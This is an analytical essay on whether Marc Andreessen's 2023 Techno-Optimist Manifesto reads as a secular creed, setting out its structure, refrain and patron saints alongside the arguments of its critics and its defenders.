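# Is Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto a secular creed? The critics' reading and the replies

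## What the manifesto says and how it is written

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is an essay by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in praise of technology, free markets and economic growth. He published it on 16 October 2023 in his Substack newsletter and on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the investment firm that he and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Several critics read it as a creed, meaning a fixed statement of shared belief that members of a faith recite rather than argue for. Some also call the outlook behind it a secular religion, meaning a worldview without a god that they think functions as a religion, with doctrine, saints, enemies and a promised salvation. In its note to a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) answered listeners' questions, a16z instead presents the essay as a challenge to pessimism, arguing that technology "can be a force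 for growth, progress, and abundance". Much of the dispute depends on Andreessen's wording.

As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first web browser to show images within a page. He then co-founded Netscape, the browser company whose 1995 stock market launch made him famous. His firm now backs AI companies, among many others. The news site Axios, in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, described him as often saying aloud what other technologists and investors think, and noted that he would be a star guest the following week at a forum on AI run by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. His access to government has grown since. President Trump appointed him to a council of science and technology advisers in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*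 (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, reported in June that he had also joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders.

### From growth to abundance

The essay has about 5,200 words in 15 parts, according to Jones (2023), *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, a report for the magazine *Fortune*. Jones compared its frequent line breaks to those of a poem. The essay opens with three quotations. In one, the writer Marian Tupy asks what changed in the 18th century to make living standards rise rapidly for many people after thousands of years of very slow growth.

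Andreessen begins the manifesto, under the heading "Lies", with "We are being lied to". He does not name the liars, but he lists what they tell us: that technology takes jobs, lowers wages, increases inequality, damages health and the environment, and is always on the point of ruining everything. Under the next heading, "Truth", he counters in a few short lines that technology built our civilisation. One of these lines, "I am here to bring the good news", is the only sentence in the essay where he writes "I" in his own voice.

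The manifesto sets out its thesis under the next six headings: "Technology", "Markets", "The Techno-Capital Machine", "Intelligence", "Energy" and "Abundance". The thesis is that everything good depends on growth, technology is the only source of growth that does not run out, free markets steer technology towards what people want, and AI speeds up the whole process. This is techno-optimism, the view that technological progress is on the whole the main source of human well-being and that people should hasten it.

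Andreessen argues for technology by elimination. Growth, he writes, has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says developed societies are losing population and the use of natural resources has sharp limits, which leaves technology as "the only perpetual source of growth". His measure is productivity, the amount people can produce from given inputs, and he credits its rise with higher wages, lower prices and new industries. He holds that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", even one that technology caused, and cites past successes: the Green Revolution for starvation, electric lighting for darkness and vaccines for pandemics.

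Andreessen presents markets as the mechanism for deciding what gets built. He takes the "Knowledge Problem" from Friedrich Hayek. The people closest to a purchase know what they want and what they can supply, and prices pass that knowledge along. A central planner is too far from both buyer and seller to match it. Andreessen also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

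Andreessen gives several answers to the fear that machines will leave people without work. He cites David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is best in the world at everything will buy most things from others, because making them would take time from more valuable work. Andreessen infers that a properly free market keeps employment high at any level of technology. He also argues that technology raises wages by making workers more productive, and that job growth "can continue forever" because human wants are infinite. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because he thinks people need to be useful. He does not reject welfare as such, and writes that profits are aligned with a system that protects the vulnerable, since markets create the wealth that pays for it.

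Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He argues that falling prices free up people's money, which creates demand for new products, and that each technical advance brings the next one sooner. He wants people to deliberately speed up this spiral, an aim he calls accelerationism.

The spiral runs on intelligence and energy. Andreessen values AI because he thinks it multiplies intelligence. He calls it "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", a universal problem solver that will work both by itself and as an aid to human minds, and he believes we are "poised for an intelligence takeoff". He expects AI to prevent many deaths, from car crashes to pandemics, and calls the deaths caused by slowing it "a form of murder". For energy, he favors nuclear fission now and fusion later. He would raise everyone's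 energy consumption to the level of rich countries and then multiply the total by a thousand. He envisions a future in which physical goods cost as little as pencils do today and 50 billion people or more live on Earth, with others on other planets.

After the section "Abundance", Andreessen mostly leaves economics behind and writes about character, values and opponents. Under "Becoming Technological Supermen", he urges readers to become "the kind of people who can advance technology". He also adapts a passage in that section from what he calls "a manifesto of a different time and place", so that technology becomes "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". The source is the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's Futurist Manifesto of 1909, where the passage is about poetry.

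### The refrain and the saints

The word "creed" comes from the Latin *credo*, "I believe", and the Nicene Creed, which Christian bishops adopted in 325, begins "We believe". Many sentences in Andreessen's essay begin the same way. Jones counted the phrase 113 times, and the political scientist Henry Farrell gives the same figure in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023). The exact words "we believe" occur 112 times, and the 113th case is "we also believe", in a line about overcoming nature.

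The manifesto uses its refrain, "We believe", unevenly. The phrase does not appear under "Lies" or "Truth". It appears 21 times under "Markets", often followed by a reason, an economist's name or a historical claim. It appears 29 times under "Technological Values", where it mostly introduces a virtue or a preference. Two paragraphs in that section read, in full, "We believe in bravery, in courage" and "We believe in the truth."

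The essay closes with a list of 56 names under the heading "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". Andreessen offers them "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations" and tells readers that if they read these people's work, "you too will become a Techno-Optimist". He quotes or credits some of them in the essay, including Nordhaus and Ricardo, but without references. Economists are the largest group, among them Adam Smith, Hayek and Milton Friedman. The list also includes the computing pioneers Ada Lovelace and John von Neumann, the physicist Richard Feynman, Friedrich Nietzsche, Andy Warhol, Marinetti, and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand.

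The names are in alphabetical order by first name, except that three social media accounts come first. Two of these, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, belong to founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement of the early 2020s that wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to ground it in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They wrote that life began as matter that rearranged itself to extract energy from its surroundings.

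Andreessen never writes "e/acc" in the essay, but his arguments clearly overlap with that movement's. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper critical of e/acc, lists four of the movement's main arguments: everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, human wants are infinite, and a feedback loop should drive intelligence and energy to infinity. All four appear in the manifesto in nearly the same words, and the paper may well have taken its list from there. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three outlooks on AI risk and uses the manifesto as its only example of accelerationism, because accelerationists have few formal organisations that could speak for them.

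At least one sympathetic reader also noticed a likeness to religion. Max Olson, whose note appears above the text on Substack, found the manifesto "very closely aligned" with a personal belief system, and then wondered whether this ideology, along with e/acc, was "slowly moving toward religion status".

### The enemies

Near the end, Andreessen writes "We have enemies", and adds that they "are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He claims that society has faced a "mass demoralization campaign" for six decades, "against technology and against life", under a dozen names. The first six are "existential risk"; "sustainability"; "ESG", the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies; the United Nations' "Sustainable Development Goals"; "social responsibility"; and "stakeholder capitalism", the doctrine that a company has obligations to its workers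 and neighbours as well as its shareholders. The other six are the "Precautionary Principle", under which, in its strict form, makers of a possibly dangerous technology must show that it is safe before using it; "trust and safety", the industry's term for work against abuse on online platforms; "tech ethics"; "risk management"; "de-growth"; and "the limits of growth". He traces the campaign to "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism".

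An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. In the AI debate, the term usually refers to the fear that people will build systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare Andreessen's position with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals to disempower humanity and wipe it out, and wants governments to be able to halt development. Andreessen uses the phrase "existential risk" once, in this list, without defining it, and never uses the phrase "AI safety". Axios noticed that other terms are missing too, including "climate change" and "unintended consequences".

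The manifesto follows the campaign with a second litany, thirteen sentences that start "Our enemy is". The list begins with stagnation and includes socialism and central planning, but also corruption, monopolies and cartels, which many critics of the technology industry would also list. Andreessen also attacks speech control, the "ivory tower" and institutions that have outlived their purpose. He gives the Precautionary Principle its own sentence, though he has already named it as part of the campaign. He says that it would have blocked almost all progress since the discovery of fire, blames it for the failure to build nuclear power plants on a large scale, and calls it "deeply immoral". The last enemy is Nietzsche's Last Man, who wants only comfort and no longer strives for anything, and Andreessen quotes Nietzsche on him at length.

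Andreessen maintains the distinction between ideas and people to the end of this part, but his description of the people is unflattering. He calls those who accept the bad ideas "captured" and says they suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for a festering resentment that warps a person's values. He writes that techno-optimists "must help them find their way out", then invites everyone to join, saying "The water is warm."

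### "We are not Utopians"

Other passages fit a religious reading less easily. Just after the promise of 50 billion people, under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", Andreessen writes "we are not Utopians" and sides with what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the Constrained Vision, which takes human nature as flawed and more or less fixed and looks for arrangements that work anyway. Andreessen says this means "taking people as they are, testing ideas empirically" and leaving people free to choose. He believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", with change happening at the margin and "fallen humanity" doing the best it can.

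He also writes about religion directly. He says the "ultimate moral defense of markets" is that they turn people "who otherwise would raise armies and start religions" towards peaceful and productive work. Later, under "The Meaning of Life", he calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". He says material abundance "opens the space for religion, for politics", and for each person's choice of how to live. He does not tell readers how to fill that space.

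Andreessen endorses free inquiry, the scientific method and the right to challenge experts. He borrows a line he attributes to Feynman, who would rather have questions without answers than "answers that can't be questioned". Just before his list of patron saints, he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined" and concludes that people have a duty to be optimistic because what happens is up to them.

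## The critics' case that it is a profession of faith

Critics who call the manifesto a creed can mean three things. Some mean that it is written as a list of beliefs in the first person plural. Some mean that it does for investors and engineers what a religion does for a congregation. Others mean that Andreessen asks for belief where he owes evidence. Most critics shift from one charge to another, often within a paragraph, but each charge needs different support. Anyone can check the first by reading the text. To establish the second, a critic would have to look at the people who accept the manifesto's beliefs. The third can be judged without mentioning religion.

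### The form of a creed

Farrell twice compared the manifesto to a Christian creed in late 2023. On the group blog Crooked Timber he called it an "apostolic credo" for the Religion of Progress, and in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay for *The Economist*, he called it a Nicene creed for the cult of progress. The Apostles' Creed begins "I believe" and grew out of baptism, where a convert speaks for himself, whereas the bishops at Nicaea wrote "We believe" to settle a dispute over doctrine and exclude the losing side. The Nicene comparison is better because Andreessen also speaks for a group and names the people he thinks have gone wrong.

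*Vibe-coding Religion*, a recent Substack essay by a Christian with experience of venture capital, gives the fullest list of the manifesto's religious elements. The writer finds in the refrain the same repetition that the Church has used for seventeen centuries, along with a god (the techno-capital machine), a devil (the list of enemies), a list of saints and a closing commission, "It's time to build". Farrell later added a "schedule of sins", in which slowing AI is the mortal sin.

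Other readers find the manifesto less like a church. A contributor to *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026), published by The Immanent Frame, the Social Science Research Council's forum on religion, heard a "creedal note" in it but compared it to the American yard signs that tell passers-by the household believes science is real. The contributor's example is "We believe in evolution", which appears twice in the manifesto. Both times, Andreessen says he believes in competition because he believes in evolution, and in evolution because he believes in life. The comparison is useful because a yard sign shows neighbours which side a household is on without anybody taking it for a religion.

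The claim about form is the easiest of the three to prove, but the least follows from it. Andreessen wrote something shaped like a creed, and he surely knew it, since he included a list of "patron saints." Critics have occasionally read too much into that joke. In *Tech Agnostic*, a 2024 book on technology as a religion, Epstein writes that investors like Andreessen pronounce themselves the patron saints of techno-optimism, but Andreessen gave the title only to other people.

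### The religion of the engineers

Farrell's larger claim is that the manifesto revives what Hayek called the "religion of the engineers". Two centuries ago the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed that people should worship progress, with Isaac Newton as chief saint. A 21-member Council of Newton, the "elect of humanity", would direct the advance of the sciences. Saint-Simon's followers built a movement on these ideas. Hayek, a longtime critic of central planning, later described with some glee how the movement collapsed into feuding sects.

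Farrell thinks Andreessen, who lists Hayek among his saints, has rebuilt the Saint-Simonianism that Hayek mocked. Hayek quotes an early Saint-Simonian journal on humanity's destiny "to exploit and modify external nature to its greatest advantage". Farrell compares this with Andreessen's lines on overcoming nature, in which humanity is "the apex predator". He also argues that both movements use a magnificent future to dismiss the disagreements of the present, and that both treat anyone who opposes a tiny, self-elected elite as an enemy of progress. The object of worship, however, has changed from the state to markets.

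That change seems to me a bigger one than Farrell allows.

Hayek objected to the Saint-Simonians that no council could know enough to run a society, and Andreessen repeats that objection as the Knowledge Problem. He proposes no council and counts central planning among his enemies. Farrell answers that Hayek plays a more complicated role than his admirers notice. Following the political theorist Corey Robin, he says that Hayek expected rich elites to guide a system that only looks decentralised. On that reading, the new religion does have a council, made up of the founders and investors who decide what gets built. Several readers of Farrell's blog post objected that this would be a religion of entrepreneurs, and that he should leave engineers out of it.

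Farrell worries that the faith hides political choices. He relies on *Power and Progress*, a 2023 book in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the gains from new technology spread widely only when workers and others can organise to claim a share. Companies already use AI to replace or watch workers, and Acemoglu and Johnson regard this as a decision people could make differently. Farrell finds no room for such decisions in the manifesto, only the Good and the Enemies of Progress.

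This leads to Farrell's harshest phrase, "a prosperity gospel for venture capitalists, founders and wannabes". The prosperity gospel is a strand of Christian preaching in which God rewards faith with wealth. In the version Farrell describes, profit and progress always go together, so an investor who makes money is certain to do good. The manifesto supports this reading, since Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic". But he bases that claim on an economist's estimate, not on revelation.

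### Who gains from the faith

In *No Exit Opportunities*, a 2024 essay for the journal *American Affairs*, Farrell asks why clever people would believe this. He opens with Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market, assigned his users libertarian reading, and trusted competition to keep the market free of violence. Ulbricht later paid for several murders to protect the business, although probably nobody died. Farrell accuses no other technologist of anything similar. He uses the case to show how easily people mistake their business model for a political philosophy, and how little of the contradiction they can see from inside.

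Farrell proposes ordinary self-persuasion as the mechanism. He cites the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber for the idea that people readily find arguments for what they already want and miss the flaws in them, especially among friends who agree. Andreessen's firm invests in crypto and AI start-ups, and the donations it organises for friendly politicians promote both its investments and its causes. Farrell insists that this is "very far from crude cynicism". He finds real idealism in both movements and thinks it makes the error harder to spot, because the ideals match the firm's portfolio so well.

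Farrell wanted to persuade the people he was describing. In *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, a note in his newsletter, he explained that he had not written the essay for Silicon Valley's critics, some of whom would find it too mild. Much of his advice is to read Andreessen's saints more carefully. Schumpeter thought capitalist progress depended on the state's power to tax and spend as well as on entrepreneurs. Nick Land imagined that his techno-capital machine would devour human individuality and perhaps replace the human race, but Andreessen leaves out that part of the theory.

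Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, gives a less charitable reading in *Conjuring the End*, an essay published in January 2025 on the international law blog Opinio Juris. She reads the manifesto as "a classic tale of good and evil", in which technology liberates the human soul, enemies stand in the way, and victory brings abundance at an unspecified date. She places it within what she calls techno-eschatology. Eschatology is the doctrine of the last things, in Christianity usually death, judgement, heaven and hell. In techno-eschatology, people attach the hope of salvation and the fear of judgement to machines.

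Schwarz thinks the story is "ultimately, about money". In her account, prominent investors announce that a technology will inevitably save or destroy the world, and they repeat the claim until listeners take it for fact. A start-up working on that technology then appears crucial to the future, other investors pay more for a share of it, and the early investors profit. A vague prophecy helps because it can draw in more people. Like Farrell, she applies the same analysis to the camp that fears AI.

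This plausibly describes how excitement raises prices, but Schwarz gives no example where she can separate the effect of the prophecy from that of the product. Her emphasis on inevitability also fits only part of the manifesto. Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "never ends", but he also endorses Deutsch's view that the future is open and that people must make it good.

Unlike Schwarz, who focuses on money, Paris Marx, the technology critic behind the newsletter Disconnect, focuses on power. Marx writes that the industry promised convenience, prosperity and empowerment after the 2008 recession, but the public turned against the companies as inequality rose, work became precarious and a handful of people made enormous fortunes. Steve Jobs had used faith to sell products, but Marx thinks Andreessen's appeal to faith is closer to a threat to treat people as enemies unless they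 accept a worldview that justifies the power of technology billionaires.

This reading builds on *The Religion of Technology* (1997), by the historian David Noble. Noble held that technology and religion are "merged, and always have been". He rejected the common view that they are opposites, or that one replaces the other as societies develop. He traced the connection through the religious orders that encouraged technical work and through millenarianism, the expectation of a coming age of perfection. As Epstein summarises him, the urge to invent has the same source as the urge to perfect ourselves spiritually. Noble wanted people to give up the otherworldly dreams and put their skills to humane use in this world.

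Marx draws on Noble to explain where the manifesto's faith comes from and what it does. Noble wrote that the expectation of salvation through technology had become an "unspoken orthodoxy". He argued that it leads people to defer to those who make the promises and distracts them from more urgent concerns. Believers then dismiss requests for evidence, even of economic value, as irrational. Marx finds all of this in Andreessen, who attributes doubts about technology to a demoralisation campaign.

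Noble's thesis is too broad to show that the manifesto in particular is religious. If a thousand years of invention have been a religious endeavour, the thesis applies equally to ordinary inventions such as the dishwasher. The word "unspoken" also doesn't fit a belief that Andreessen declares more than a hundred times. The Convivial Society's *Secularization Comes for the Religion of Technology* suggests one way to reconcile the two, by treating techno-optimist manifestos as a symptom of that religion's secularisation. People rarely write out a creed while everyone still takes it for granted. The bishops met at Nicaea because Christians were quarrelling, and Andreessen likewise writes in response to a dispute, opening with "We are being lied to".

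Most of these accounts of the faith's function say little about the people who hold it. Farrell, Schwarz and Marx infer what it does from the text, from history and from its author's interests, and none of them surveys believers. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, interviewed nearly two hundred people for his book, but the book is about all of "tech", including smartphones, and the manifesto is one of many examples. He defines religion as the institutions, cultures, identities, rituals, values and beliefs through which people bind themselves together and find meaning. The manifesto supplies beliefs and values, but showing whether it also binds people together would take evidence about its readers.

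Some of the evidence comes from inside the movement. Effective accelerationism describes itself as a "meta-religion", according to Farrell, and at least one admirer of the manifesto wondered whether it was turning into a religion. The Immanent Frame's *The Future of the Religious Past* (2026) treats "techno-religion" in Silicon Valley as a puzzle for sociology, which has assumed that religion and science-based technology are at odds.

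### Belief in place of evidence

Bhalla and Robinson (2023) made the third charge most plainly in *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In*, published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs four days after the manifesto. They called the manifesto "more a religious catechism" than a manifesto. An excerpt on the Genetic Literacy Project's website includes that phrase and the complaint that Andreessen offers only assertion, but omits the long economic argument behind that complaint.

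Bhalla and Robinson quote eleven of the "We believe" lines and think Andreessen substantiates none of them. He cites Milton Friedman for the claim that human wants are infinite but does not explain why it is true. He states that the Earth can hold 50 billion people without showing that it could sustain them. He adopts the economist David Friedman's view that people do things for others only out of love, for money or under force. Bhalla and Robinson reply that people also act from a sense of fairness, and cite the primatologist Frans de Waal on the evolution of morality.

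They then test the belief in abundance. If markets and technology create plenty for everyone, the plenty that already exists should reach everyone. The world grows enough calories to feed everyone, they write, but the UN counts 2.37 billion people without adequate food, while 77 per cent of farmland goes to raising livestock. Using the World Inequality Database, they calculate that between 2009 and 2019 average income rose by about $1,800 a year for the richest tenth of humanity and by $5 a year for the poorest tenth.

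These numbers seriously weaken the idea that growth by itself is enough to provide for the poor. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that markets have lifted more people out of poverty than anything else, because comparing the gains of rich and poor does not show what another system would have achieved. They also make "catechism" a slightly awkward label. Unlike the Nicene Creed, the manifesto makes some ordinary claims about the economy, which Bhalla and Robinson can check against the World Inequality Database whether or not Andreessen defended them.

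Marx also accuses Andreessen of not "laying out facts and figures" because the truth matters less to him than "vibes", and then answers him with facts. Productivity grew at its slowest rate in decades in the 2010s, when the industry was promising that robots and AI would transform work. That is awkward for Andreessen, who measures what technology achieves by productivity. Marx also disputes Andreessen's claim that markets divert people from raising armies, noting that the first generation of Silicon Valley's silicon transistors went into nuclear missiles.

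The astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about the futures that technology billionaires imagine. In an interview for Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he complained that Andreessen poses as the keeper of the true scientific method. Becker said that a scientist stays curious and expects to be wrong, rather than starting from a statement of beliefs about how the world works. Andreessen does praise the testing of ideas in the manifesto, but he names no result that would lead him to give one up.

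A critic can make this complaint without mentioning faith. *The False Promise of the Techno Optimist*, a review in the conservative magazine The American Mind, calls the reasoning slipshod and the opponents largely imaginary, and points out that Andreessen never defines "technology". That is a serious gap in an essay that makes technology the only lasting source of growth.

### A poor religion

*Vibe-coding Religion*, written by a Christian, objects to the manifesto because it is a bad religion, not because it is religious. "Vibe-coding" means describing a program to an AI model and shipping the code unread, which works until something unexpected breaks it. The paper argues that Andreessen has done the same with faith. He has taken a creed, a devil and a set of saints from a tradition he hasn't read, and has left out grace, which made the rest bearable. Grace here means forgiveness and a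 worth that people don't have to earn and can't lose.

The argument draws on the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, who distinguished religion, the human effort to climb to God by one's own works, from the Christian gospel, in which God comes down instead. By that standard, Silicon Valley is still religious and has returned to the oldest religion, that of the builders of the tower of Babel, who wanted to make a name for themselves. The writer accepts building out of gratitude for what one has received, but objects to building to prove one's worth.

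A reader who does not share the writer's theology has no particular reason to mind the absence of grace in an essay about economic growth. But the writer has noticed something about the manifesto's morals that the secular critics mostly pass over. Andreessen prizes merit and achievement and thinks people need to be useful, but he has little to offer those who are not.

Nicholas Low makes a similar complaint on Nietzsche's behalf. Low (2024), written while he was a scholar at Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions, argued that people are losing their humility before the idea of superhuman beings. In a 2026 essay for the magazine The Point, Low calls the manifesto "superhumanist" and sees in such thinking a drive towards self-deification, in which people make human flourishing the highest value and then try to become gods.

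Low thinks Nietzsche would have disowned the manifesto. Nietzsche distrusted the faith that knowledge can heal all ills, and he imagined a superhuman who would no longer count suffering as an objection to life, whereas Andreessen wants technology to remove suffering. Andreessen also admires strength and adventure, yet he praises markets for steering people into "peacefully productive pursuits", which Low considers work for Nietzsche's Last Man. Andreessen names the Last Man as his final enemy, but Low concludes that the manifesto's "technological supermen" would be last men themselves.

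## What Andreessen and his defenders reply

Andreessen and his defenders have mostly responded not to the claim that his manifesto is a creed but to journalists who, in the weeks after he published it, accused him of bad economics, utopianism and knowing nothing about poor people. Only the blogger Kevin Drum replied directly to Farrell's "Religion of Progress". The other replies are still relevant, because critics who call the manifesto a creed usually also say that its beliefs lack support or that it promises paradise.

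### Ordinary economics

James Pethokoukis (2023), in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, gives the fullest defence of the content. Pethokoukis, a policy analyst, had published his own techno-optimist book two weeks before the manifesto. He sums up the charge in three hostile articles, from TechCrunch, Gizmodo and the *Financial Times*, as "blind faith in markets and technology", and calls this attack "cartoonish".

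Pethokoukis bases his case on a causal chain he calls the Arrow of Prosperity. Better technology raises productivity, higher productivity makes the economy grow, and growth raises everyone's income in the long run. For the early links, he cites the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis on diminishing returns. A second tractor helps a farmer less than the first, and a third helps even less. A country that only adds machines or workers therefore gains less from each addition, so lasting growth has to come from better technology. Andreessen reaches nearly the same conclusion by elimination. Gizmodo's writer cited one of Andreessen's sentences about productivity as an example of "bad libertarian economics". Pethokoukis replies that it is "total Econ 101 stuff", and he can also quote Paul Krugman, who is no libertarian, on the importance of productivity.

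In Pethokoukis's interview, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the only criticism Andreessen accepted was that the manifesto is a "hodgepodge". He said that Clinton-era Democrats would have been fine with a lot of it, and that ideas that were conventional 30 years ago now sound radical. He also said that when people finally grasp how markets set wages, it is "almost like a little religious experience", a comparison that perhaps helps his critics.

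This shows that the manifesto contains some respectable economics. But the critics' main objection is to the last step in the argument. Diminishing returns explain why growth needs technology, but not who gets the proceeds. Pethokoukis comes closest to that question when he quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who writes that people resisted labour-replacing machines for millennia. He takes this as a warning about resistance and does not discuss the workers whom the machines replaced. He is also more cautious than Andreessen, who writes that more technology can solve any material problem. Pethokoukis speaks of the long run and gives government "a big role", including research that business tends not to do. One commenter on the article agreed "100%" that technology drives prosperity but objected that "not every human problem is about economic growth".

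In the October 2023 podcast with Horowitz, transcribed in StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen answered the question of who gains. Markets help the poorest most, he argued, because they create jobs outside the state's control and lower prices, which has the same effect as a raise. The very rich always had silk stockings, and markets made such things cheap enough for everyone else. His favourite example is the "digital divide", the 1990s fear that only well-off people would own computers. More people now have smartphones and internet access, he said, than have electricity or running water at home.

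He is wrong about electricity, which about nine people in ten had by 2023, when roughly a third of humanity was still offline. His broader point holds, since phones did reach poor countries very quickly. But Andreessen himself told Pethokoukis that prices have risen in health care, education and housing. He said an American degree is heading for a million dollars and a wall-sized television for a hundred. He blames barriers to innovation in those sectors and may be right, but poor families meanwhile spend much more on rent than on televisions.

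### An inheritance from the Enlightenment

Kevin Drum, in *Progress is good*, accepts that there is a Religion of Progress and asks why Farrell has such contempt for it. Drum writes that before the Enlightenment, people assumed their lives would stay much the same from birth to death. Then change became fast enough to notice within a lifetime, and eventually people decided they should seek it out. He finds an early form of this idea in Francis Bacon and says it was in general circulation by the middle of the 18th century. He grants that technology has done harm, citing climate change, but says the world's prosperity depends on technology. He expects advanced AI to bring more progress with fewer side effects, because it will know more and think more broadly.

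Drum also suspects much of the backlash is about Andreessen's "triumphalist language". He says he has read only a few bits of the manifesto and does not want to read the rest, but he guesses he would more or less agree with a toned-down version. One of his readers complained that he had written about 350 words in defence of a text he refused to read.

Drum's history does not answer Farrell's complaint. Farrell objects to a faith in which investors learn that profits and progress "point in exactly the same direction". Drum quotes this passage, then defends progress without discussing profits. A reader could accept everything he writes about the Enlightenment and still think that some profitable inventions make life worse. The manifesto also offends through its claims, not only its tone. When Andreessen lists "risk management" and "sustainability" among the names of a campaign against life,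 he is making a claim that an editor could tone down only by deleting it.

Andreessen chose the tone on purpose. He told Pethokoukis that he "really kind of amped up the feeling" to give readers energy and a sense that the direction is morally good. He had in mind a 22-year-old finishing a degree and deciding whether to work for the government, join a big company or start a new one. He said the essay would be worth it if it reached another dozen Elon Musks. A reader of the interview pointed out that Musk himself had called for a pause on large AI systems. Andreessen said founders constantly hear that they are "bad and evil for trying", and that he wrote the essay when he could not take it any more. He blames elites for this criticism and thinks the public is mostly happy with technology. He recalled a survey in which public trust in big technology companies, which was supposedly in crisis,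 had slipped from about 72 per cent to 70.

Horowitz defends the style more simply. People wanted Andreessen to write "on one hand" and "on the other hand", he said on the podcast, "but it's a manifesto". That is fair, since nobody expects a manifesto to be balanced. But Horowitz also concedes that Andreessen wrote to stir and recruit people, which is a large part of what critics mean when they compare the essay's form to a creed.

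Andreessen was less rigid in conversation than in print. He complained on the podcast that most of the attacks were on him, not his ideas, and said he would like "a better class of critic". Horowitz had opened the same episode by mocking the expensive schools the TechCrunch writers attended. But Andreessen called one objection really smart. In the passage on love, money and force, which Bhalla and Robinson had also attacked, he had written that love does not scale. Someone on Twitter answered that many inventors and artists do work for strangers out of love. Andreessen's praise for an objection to one of his "We believe" lines is weak evidence against the idea that he holds them as dogma.

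### Slouching towards utopia

Pethokoukis told Andreessen that critics accuse him of utopianism, saying he is the one with the unconstrained vision, in which technologists run everything and nobody suffers. Andreessen, who hopes for a better world rather than a perfect one, replied with the economist Brad DeLong's phrase "slouching towards utopia". He said that people, including technologists, are "deeply flawed", and so are the technologies they build. In his view, improvement comes in small steps because some fallible person has to sit down and write the code.

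Andreessen, with Horowitz, used the myth of Prometheus to make a similar point about tools. Fire gave early people warmth and cooked food, and it was a weapon from the beginning. Every important technology has had both kinds of use, and Andreessen would adopt new technologies and deal with the problems as they arise. Horowitz thought that even some thoughtful critics had misread the manifesto as a call to let technology run wild.

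Andreessen came closest to answering the charge that his manifesto is a creed when a listener asked about dependence on machines. He said that much of the history of civilisation is a debate about which gods to worship, which moral principles to follow and how to order society. Expecting technology and markets to settle such questions puts "too much of a burden" on them, he said, and people should look "inside the human soul" instead. This answer suggests that his techno-optimism is not a religion, if a religion has to tell people what life is for.

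In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, published in *Fortune* the day after the manifesto appeared, Meyer (2023) disputes Andreessen's claim that he is not a utopian. He points to Andreessen's promises, which include cutting as many prices as possible to effectively zero and driving quality of life "into the stratosphere". He finds it just as implausible that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy, since the course of a society's progress is always political. Meyer has nothing against optimism and wants abundance too, but he thinks risk management and tech ethics could help a society choose how to get there. He also thinks Andreessen attacks everyone whose views fall between his own and those of the most extreme pessimists.

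Andreessen had been more willing to use the word "utopia" a few months earlier. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he imagined AI replacing all human labour, then replacing people again in the new jobs that followed. He wrote that the result would be "a straight spiral up to a material utopia" and added, "We should be so lucky."

Meyer and Andreessen are partly arguing about different things. Andreessen consistently denies that people or governments can become perfect. Meyer is concerned with the future Andreessen envisions, which is not made modest by a modest account of how to reach it. DeLong is also an awkward ally here, because in *Slouching Towards Utopia* he asks why a century of unprecedented growth solved the problem of producing enough but still failed to distribute it well.

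### Noah Smith's version

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, endorsed the manifesto but rewrote its central idea in terms he could defend. Smith (2023), in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, splits the outlook into two beliefs. "Positive" techno-optimism holds that people still have a lot of useful technology to discover, and "normative" techno-optimism holds that new technology will make the world better. Smith expects huge advances in autonomous drones but thinks armies will be their main users, so he is optimistic about drones only in the positive sense. He also divides each belief into a passive form, which holds that things will turn out well whatever people do, and an active form, which holds that the outcome depends on what they do. Smith is mostly an active optimist in both senses.

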